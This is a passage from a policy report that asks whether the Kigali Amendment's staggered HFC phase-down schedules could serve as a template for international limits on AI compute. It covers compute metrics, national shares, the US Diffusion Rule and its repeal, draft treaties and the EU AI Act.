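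Even with a generous discount, the budget looks tight for HFCs, because developing countries also have to finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030. In May TEAP put the cost of the HCFC work at $451 million to $573 million, and of running costs such as national ozone offices at $129 million. If the Fund paid both in full, it would have at most $115 million left for HFCs, against an estimated need of at least $702 million. Countries will probably have to postpone some HFC projects. This is easier for Group 1, because its surplus lets many members meet the 2029 limit without cutting anything. Group 2's freeze starts in the middle of this budget period, and a country that needs to convert factories before its first cut in 2032 may have to wait until the next period for most of the money.

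### What the schedules are worth to the climate

The Secretariat cites an estimate that the agreed schedules will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions by 2050. That would avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The benefit grows so much after 2050 because HFCs replaced in the next two decades would otherwise have kept accumulating in equipment and leaking.

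These estimates cover the whole amendment, but the effect of Group 2's delay can be roughly calculated. The ten countries' combined baseline could plausibly be 400 million tonnes, given their reported HFC use and the HCFC share. With that baseline, if their use had been growing by 10 per cent a year, Group 2's terms would let them consume about 3 billion tonnes more by 2050 than Group 1's terms. At 5 per cent growth, the difference would be about 2 billion tonnes.

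The larger figure is less than 4 per cent of the 80 billion tonnes, or roughly 0.004°C by mid-century if warming falls in proportion. The actual effect could be larger after 2050, and it would be smaller if countries do not use their full allowances. The larger figure averages about 110 million tonnes a year from 2024 to 2050. Group 1's unused allowance in 2024 was at least 316 million tonnes, so the HCFC share that the formula gives every developing country may well affect the climate more than the later dates for ten of them.

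## What an AI schedule would measure and how far states differ

Kigali's schedules are based on a quantity that governments can count. A tonne of HFC-134a is the same in every country, and customs officers can check the cylinders at the border. An AI agreement could limit several things, and the choice would affect how much states appear to differ and whether a national baseline makes sense.

### Four things to limit

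| Quantity | What one would count | Who could count it | Does a national baseline make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips | Combined computing power of the chips in a country | Chip makers, customs offices, data-centre operators | Yes, once states agree whose chips they are |
| Largest training run | Operations used to produce one model | The developer, with inspectors checking its records | Hardly, since the limit applies to a model |
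| Tested capabilities | Scores on agreed tests | Evaluators with access to the model | No |
| New data-centre capacity | Megawatts added each year | Grid operators, planning offices, satellite analysts | Yes |

Installed chips are the closest match to HFCs. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, much as the ozone treaty converts gases into CO2-equivalent. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, count Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. Counting could start at the factory, because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

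HFC consumption is a yearly flow, whereas installed chips are a stock that stays in use for years. The nearest equivalent of HFC consumption would be the chips a country makes and imports in a year, minus those it exports. A freeze on that flow would still let the stock grow. If a country's stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, the latest year's additions make up 70 per cent of it. Adding the same amount each year would nearly quadruple the stock in four years, if no chips wore out.

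A common ceiling would work better for a limit on training runs. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations per run, for example, could apply equally to a laboratory in California and one in Riyadh. Negotiators could still give states different ceilings or dates, but they would have to choose them directly because they could not derive them from a country's past consumption.

Outsiders also find training runs hard to measure. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He halved his estimate of the computing power involved after the company disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year took fewer than 10²⁶. The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so a treaty would have to set a conversion between precisions. By Nesov's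 figures, older Nvidia chips do 8-bit operations twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do them 4.4 times as fast.

Tests of what a model can do measure the actual concern most directly, but they are the hardest to turn into a number that rivals would accept. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. The scale predicts most scores fairly well, but its predictions for Claude models are too low on coding and too high on a test that uses images. Scores also change with the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power it may use to answer.

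Evaluators need access that a company, let alone a rival government, may not want to give. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. An international inspectorate would face the same objection from states as well as companies. A capability also has no natural national total, because once a developer in one country publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it and the capability is soon available everywhere.

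OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, which can make a large difference. According to figures from Kaplan's essay reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index despite having nearly the same loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them alike.

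New data-centre capacity is the easiest quantity for other states to observe. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, reports that builders began clearing land at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running by June 2025. Other states would have had about twenty months' notice of the new capacity. By contrast, parties to the Kigali Amendment learn how much HFC a country consumed only after the year has ended.

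Capacity in megawatts is a poor measure of the chips a data centre holds. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. China therefore has 43 per cent of the American level by capacity, but only about 14 per cent by AI chips. Much of the capacity serves ordinary computing, and Huawei's chips do less work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's. A baseline in megawatts would give China a larger share relative to the United States than one in AI chips would, but each megawatt would give it less AI computing.

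### Where the compute is

The United States has most of the world's AI compute on any of these measures, though its lead varies a good deal.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 24% |
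| All data-centre power, end of 2026 | 50% | 22% | 28% |

The first row comes from customs and production records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises. The second row comes from Epoch AI's list of clusters. The third combines Epoch AI's estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of AI compute and that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent. The last row follows from the capacity figures of Everlyn and colleagues.

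All of these figures are rough, especially for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its cluster dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, but considers the national shares broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ fifteenfold. Counts of data centres also conflict. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, which implies fewer than 543 in China, but Everlyn and colleagues have mapped over 1,000 there.

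Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A baseline that used official records would leave out much of this compute, and a government would have to admit to illegal imports to have it counted.

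A more basic problem is whether to count compute towards the country where the chips are or the country whose companies use them. Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 and perhaps 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. If China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about 1.7 million are in the country. Counting by user instead of location could therefore raise China's figure by more than half. The ozone treaty settled a similar question by counting the gas in a new air conditioner towards the country whose factory filled it. States could agree on a rule for chips too, but countries that host foreign companies would want a different rule from countries that rent abroad.

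National totals also include a lot of compute that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute, roughly a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total, and argues that most AI compute probably goes to other uses. A national limit tight enough to restrain a frontier developer could also restrict recommendation systems, search and scientific work.

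### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has a computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has 1.1 million.

To reach the Horinger figure, Cottier and Bye first bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. The size and number of the units show how much heat the buildings can shed, and hence how much power the computers can draw. They left out the northern buildings, which looked nearly identical to the rest, because those had far fewer cooling towers. The four remaining buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

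Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Outside estimates can therefore show that Colossus 2 has far more capacity, but not whether Horinger is 20 per cent over a limit. Horinger may not even be among China's top three sites. Cottier and Bye name two others as likely to match or slightly exceed it, and a separate Epoch AI dataset lists a third, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, at 130,000 in January 2026. An agreement would need operators' declarations and inspectors with access to the sites.

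The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India

Kigali put the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India in the same group, but the expected growth of AI compute in the UAE, at least, sets it apart. Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE, a data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, three times Horinger's capacity. It projected 2 million by January 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has today.

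It is debatable whether these chips should count as Emirati. G42 owns them and the UAE supplies the site, but an American developer will use them. The UAE would have a large AI baseline if chips were counted by location or owner, but much of it would move to the United States if they were counted by user. The UAE's HFC figures raise a similar doubt because they include gas that traders store there for re-export.

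None of the sites in the same Epoch AI dataset is in India or Saudi Arabia. This is only weak evidence that neither country has a very large site, since the dataset also omits Horinger. Both countries fall within the roughly 18 per cent of AI compute outside the United States and China, along with Europe, Japan and everyone else. Both could grow quickly from a low base. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls America's lead fragile because of limits on power supply, slow permits and political opposition at home, and Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. But in April 2026 Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

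An AI agreement that copied Group 2's membership would put the UAE, which hosts one of the world's largest planned sites, on the same terms as countries that may have little compute. Group 2's members also differed widely in HFC use. But Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will grow eightfold in thirteen months, and HFC use did not grow that fast.

### What a four-year delay would mean for compute

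If use grows by a factor of g each year, moving the baseline period four years later multiplies the baseline by g⁴. For HFC use growing by 10 per cent a year, the multiplier was 1.46, excluding the baseline's HCFC share, which has no counterpart in AI.

AI compute grows far faster. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is also about 3.3-fold a year. The table applies the Kigali method to this rate and to some slower ones. The calculation is this report's own.

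| Yearly growth factor | Effect of a baseline four years later | Delay that has the same effect as Group 2's four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (HFCs in the earlier example) | × 1.46 | 48 months |
| 1.5 | × 5.1 | 11 months |
| 2 | × 16 | 6.6 months |
| 3.3 (AI compute since 2022) | × 119 | 3.8 months |

At the latest measured growth rate, a delay of under four months would raise a state's baseline by the same proportion as four years did for a Group 2 country. A full four years would multiply the state's baseline by 119. At Stargate UAE's projected growth rate, a delay of about ten weeks would match the Group 2 increase.

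The figure of 119 is not a forecast. It would take the world from 17.1 million to about 2 billion H100-equivalents. At about $79,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger's cost, these would cost around $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Chips will get cheaper, but growth will probably have to slow, because companies and governments are already spending almost $1 trillion a year on data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The delay in months is more reliable because it assumes the current growth rate lasts only that long. Even if growth fell to 50 per cent a year, a delay of eleven months would have the same effect as four years had for HFCs.

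Other parts of the Kigali formula also fail when compute grows this fast. Kigali's baseline is an average over three years, and the freeze begins two years after the last of those years. Suppose a state's compute is 1 unit in the first baseline year and grows 3.3-fold a year. Its baseline is the average of 1, 3.3 and 10.9, or about 5 units. In the year before the freeze it has about 36 units, so freezing at the baseline would mean shutting down 86 per cent of its compute. An AI agreement would need to take the baseline from a single date and start the freeze almost at once.

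Future baseline dates would also give states a stronger reason to rush to buy chips than countries had to stockpile HFCs. A country that stockpiles HFCs to raise its baseline has to store gas it may not need, while a state that buys extra chips gets a higher limit and can use the chips in the meantime.

Measurement uncertainty also limits how finely negotiators could divide states. The top of Horinger's confidence interval is almost four times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly fourteen months of growth at the world rate. Outsiders can't check whether a state has kept to a baseline date four months later than its neighbour's if they can't tell a site's present capacity from its capacity a year ago.

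### Why a fixed limit loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would allow, after one year, a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations when the ceiling was set, and after two years, one that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷.

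They treat a model's capability as the sum of two parts:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family the models differed in size but used the same methods and data, so differences in capability came from compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6.

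Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula implies that under a fixed compute ceiling, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 points a year, so a gain that used to take one year would take a little under two.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Across the three LLaMA families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family that gives the highest figures. A low ceiling might also loosen more slowly than a high one, because some methods yield large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. But progress may have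 sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Kaplan argues in his essay that compute has become an insufficient guide to what a model can do. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted those models.

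A training run of that size doesn't need many chips either. About 29,000 H100s, less than 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute, could finish it in 100 days if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. Horinger could do it in about five weeks, and Stargate UAE could do it in twelve days at its projected December capacity. A state that was far behind in total compute could still train such a model if it had the methods.

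backslashN thinks this is bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their new methods, on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more clusters monitors would have to find. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods have cut this to about 10²⁶, which still takes tens of thousands of chips. His point holds for now, but it would not hold for long if the compute needed fell at anything like sixfold a year.

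HFCs do not have this problem. The treaty fixes their warming values, and a tonne of HFC-134a will trap about as much heat in 2047 as it did in 2016 because engineers cannot make the gas more potent. Cutting HFC consumption by 85 per cent therefore cuts the eventual warming from that consumption by about 85 per cent, if the mix of gases in CO2-equivalent terms is as reported.

To keep the permitted capability constant, an AI compute ceiling would have to fall as fast as methods improved. If methods improved sixfold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 17 per cent of that level after one year and 3 per cent after two. Group 2 has until 2047 to reach 15 per cent of its HFC baseline. An adjustment to the ozone treaty normally takes six months to take effect, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of about 2.4.

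## Country tiers in existing and proposed AI rules

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a US export rule that sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on AI compute. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026. No company ever had to comply with it, but it set specific numbers for many of the choices that negotiators of an AI agreement would face.

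### The Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a US licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the framework. The bureau's rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government could set limits for almost every country.

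The bureau wanted the largest clusters, those able to train the most advanced models, to stay in countries where companies were unlikely to pass chips on to China or misuse them. It also wanted to keep the United States ahead. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet and exempted open-weight models.

| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 18 others, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Some 150 countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Israel and Switzerland | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau |
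| Test | Safeguards against diversion, and an industry likely to use AI in the allies' common interest | None: every country not in another tier | A US arms embargo, except for Macau |
| Chips | No licence for local companies that certify they will follow the rules | About 50,000 H100s per country up to 2027, and more for approved companies | Licences normally refused |

The Council on Foreign Relations counts 150 countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier and says many of their governments were furious. The two tests for the top tier required judgement, and the rule set no passing score for them. The Kigali Amendment put Iran, India and the UAE in one group, whereas the Diffusion Rule put Iran in a different tier from the other two.

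The rule measured chips in total processing performance, which adjusts a chip's speed for the precision of its arithmetic. A middle-tier country's cap was 790 million units, or about 50,000 H100s. The cap applied to the stock of installed chips, not to yearly imports, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. A data centre's treatment depended on its location and ownership. A Saudi company's data centre in Japan could not use the exemption for Japanese companies, because the company was headquartered outside the top tier.

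Companies could get past the country cap by applying for approval as a "validated end user", which required them to accept security conditions and a review by several US agencies. There were two kinds of approval. A company from a top-tier country could build data centres in most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from the middle tier got a separate allowance, which rose over time, in each country where it had approval. The table converts these allowances into H100s at the rate used in the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025).

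| | Country cap | Allowance per approved middle-tier company, per country |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| End of 2026 | 50,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 50,000 | 320,000 |

The right-hand column is in effect a staggered schedule. The bureau set the allowances about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so approved companies in the middle tier would have followed the leaders a year later. Unlike Kigali's limits, the allowances rose over time. The bureau published them only up to 2027 and planned annual reviews for later years, because it thought the industry was changing too fast to set them further ahead.

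These company allowances were large. The allowance for one approved Emirati company would just have covered the 250,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE in December 2026.

The bureau meant the country cap on chips to allow any model "short of the frontier", but by late 2026 even that cap might not have kept a middle-tier state from reaching the frontier. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that.

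A middle-tier government could have doubled its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips. The country would have stayed in the middle tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the official list, still named no country with the higher cap in late February 2025.

### Objections from India and the Gulf

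India's complaint resembled the one it had made about HFCs. The cap was the same for every middle-tier country, so India would have been allowed one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people and the UAE one for every 220. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarises an April 2025 meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and experts in New Delhi. The meeting recommended that Washington base the caps on population, the scale of AI adoption and "friendliness" to the United States. The first two criteria would have helped India a great deal. Participants generally accepted the aim of stopping smuggling, and nobody seems to have asked for a later start date.

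An executive from an American chip company told the meeting that India would soon reach its cap, since roughly 17,000 newer chips would use it up. Participants also worried about the 7 per cent limit because some American cloud companies already had a large presence in India. But that limit was generous in total, at seventeen times India's cap. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and 7 per cent of their combined holdings would have been about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. All five would have needed approval, and they, not Indian companies, would have owned the chips.

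India's government raised its concerns more quietly. According to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?*, the IT ministry shared its analysis with the national security adviser's office and planned to discuss the rule with Washington through an existing technology partnership.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to ease limits on AI chip exports to a group of allies including the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Halligan, 2025, *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*). He argued that customers who could not buy American chips would turn to China.

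Saudi Arabia and the UAE also had money to offer. Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, when President Trump was scheduled to be in the Gulf. Semafor's *AI chips in focus ahead of Trump's visit to the Gulf* (2025) reported a week earlier that the two countries were "dangling" $2 trillion of investment in the United States. The Commerce Department dropped the rule on the eve of his trip. American industry had also lobbied hard against it, so the Gulf offers were probably not the only reason.

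### What replaced it

Nothing replaced the rule for eighteen months. The US government went back to its 2023 controls, which required licences for China and several dozen other countries. It dealt with the Gulf case by case. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) described this as a move from multilateral coordination to bilateral deals. The Commerce Department sent a successor rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

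The repeal put India and the Gulf states under different rules. India was not on the older list, and the Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) concluded that Indian companies could now buy all the chips they needed. Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed licences, as did Bahrain, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists as a restricted destination.

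The United States was slow to license chip exports to the Gulf. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and its Saudi rival Humain in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. This was about twice what the abandoned country cap would have allowed, but much less than the companies wanted; G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year.

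In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from two restricted country groups to Country Group A:5, which contains many of America's closest allies. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the bureau said it did this because the UAE is a major US defence partner, supports American security interests and has promised to protect sensitive technology.

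Both what the UAE gained and what it gave in return are disputed. As Morgan Lewis explains, only approved entities get easier access to advanced chips, so Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) overstates the result when it describes "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. Its criticism of what the United States received is stronger. It found no new security commitments, only a reported promise that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. It also notes that, before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing alone does not show that the purchase influenced the decision.

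The current rules date from 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for five countries where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres there if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau warned that it might downgrade any country that tolerates evasion.

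The same rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the data centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or only about 760 H100s. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule therefore at least partly separates frontier AI from ordinary commercial computing, which a cap on a country's total chips can't do.

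| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | After May 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Capped | No country-wide licence | No country-wide licence |
| UAE | Capped | Licence needed | Easier access for approved entities |
| Saudi Arabia | Capped | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Capped | No country-wide licence | Licence needed, except for American companies |
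| China | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused | Case-by-case review for some chips |

Terms eased even for China, a bottom-tier country, in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips.

### Tiers set by a supplier

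The Kigali Amendment requires the richest countries to cut first and the others to follow. The Diffusion Rule's tiers ran the other way, because the United States, which had the most compute, set no limit on its own total and the tightest limits on its rivals. The rule was meant partly to preserve the American lead, so middle-tier governments had little reason to see their caps as a fair share of a common effort.

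A supplier country can set rules quickly because it needs no other country's consent. The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its official publication, while countries took seven years to agree to phase down HFCs. But the supplier can change its rules just as quickly. The UAE has had three different sets of terms in under two years, while the Kigali schedules have not changed since 2016. A government planning a data centre that takes two years to build would find it hard to rely on the American rules.

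A country that wanted better terms at Kigali had to persuade all the others, whereas under the American system it has to persuade only the US government. According to Just Security, Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

Suppliers can control buyers only while those buyers have no good alternative. American chip controls depend on one country and the firms that use its technology. Kigali's trade ban will rely on similar pressure from 2033, but by then nearly every supplier will be inside the agreement.

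### Draft treaties

Researchers have proposed agreements that states would join voluntarily. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as existing bodies audit how well countries oversee aviation safety. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each state's laws and enforcement met them. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling chips to those jurisdictions.

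The proposal creates two classes of country, certified and uncertified, but both face the same standard. A state changes class by passing the audit and gets access to trade in return. This route is clearer than those under the Diffusion Rule or Kigali, since a Group 1 country cannot move to Group 2 by meeting a test. But a poor state with no AI regulator would have to build one before it got any benefit, and the proposal has no later timetable for such states.

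Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and put all but the smallest groups of AI chips in facilities that inspectors could check.

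The draft's ceilings would be the same for laboratories in every country, with no baseline taken from past use and no grace period for developing countries. This follows from the draft's purpose, because if a model above the ceiling could endanger everyone, it would be just as dangerous in a country that had joined late or had little compute. The burden would still be unequal, since the United States and China would have to stop work already under way, while most states would give up only work they might have done later.

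Neither draft adopts Kigali's split between two groups of developing countries.

### What developing states have asked for

Developing states have mostly asked for access, money and a seat in the discussions. At India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration that refers to a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to resources such as compute. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called there for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. That is about two-thirds of what the Multilateral Fund has approved since 1990, but the proposed AI fund would not pay for compliance with any limit.

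In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, set up a 40-expert scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. No more than two panel members may share a nationality, which stops the United States and China from filling the panel. The Dialogue's remit includes helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, but the Dialogue covers only civilian uses and cannot impose limits.

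Later deadlines have played little part in these talks because there is no binding limit to postpone. India's position on the Diffusion Rule, which did set a cap, may be a better guide to what it would want from a binding agreement. Its representatives and their American partners asked for a higher cap.

### Grading models instead of states

The European Union's AI Act bases developers' duties on their models rather than on country tiers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether it is based in France, India or the United States.

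A model can change category even if its home country changes nothing. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also move the threshold as technology changes. In return for complying, the developer gets access to the European market.

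The EU AI Act staggers its deadlines by when a model reached the market, rather than by the developer's country. Developers had to meet the new duties from 2 August 2025 for new models, and they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. A company that builds its first large model in 2028 will get no extra time, even if its country had no AI industry before then.

Rules that set duties according to the model also cover activity that a country cap would miss. About 2,900 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough to finish the same run in under six months. Under the EU's approach, that buyer would have the same duties as a frontier developer if it offered the model in Europe, but no duties under the Act if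 it kept the model in its own country.

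## Whether staggered schedules suit AI

A later deadline would be much safer for some parts of an AI agreement than for others. A small state could probably take several extra years to set up a regulator without endangering anyone. Letting an ambitious state train models of any size in the meantime would be far riskier, because one dangerous model might cause the disaster the agreement was supposed to prevent.

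### What later dates could achieve

Staggered schedules can bring in states that would refuse a single date for everyone. India wanted to freeze its HFC use in 2031 and settled for 2028, and it might well have blocked an amendment that required a freeze in 2024. Wide membership would matter even more for an AI agreement than for the HFC amendment, since developers could move to states outside it. The HFC record is mixed, though, because three of the ten Group 2 countries still had not ratified the amendment by November 2026.

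A late start would also do the other members little harm if the state is far below any dangerous level and likely to stay there. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian points out that public debt leaves most developing countries little money for AI industrial policy, and recommends that they help businesses adopt AI instead. But a state with no plans to train large models loses nothing under a limit on large training runs, so it needs a delay only for administrative duties, such as passing a law, registering chips and training inspectors.

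A delay with an end date is also easier to accept than an open-ended exemption. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that both developed and developing countries have "binding, time-targeted, and measurable commitments" under the ozone treaty. For AI, it is hard to choose a date that does not come too late. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential.

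Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, with a possible two-year extension, while members work out the conditions for relaxing its limits. A state given a four-year delay would be bound by those limits for only one year, or three with the extension.

Negotiators could have a state's duties begin on a set date or when its compute reaches an agreed level, whichever comes first. The original ozone treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head worked similarly during the delay for CFCs, but the Kigali Amendment sets no such ceiling for Group 2 before 2028.

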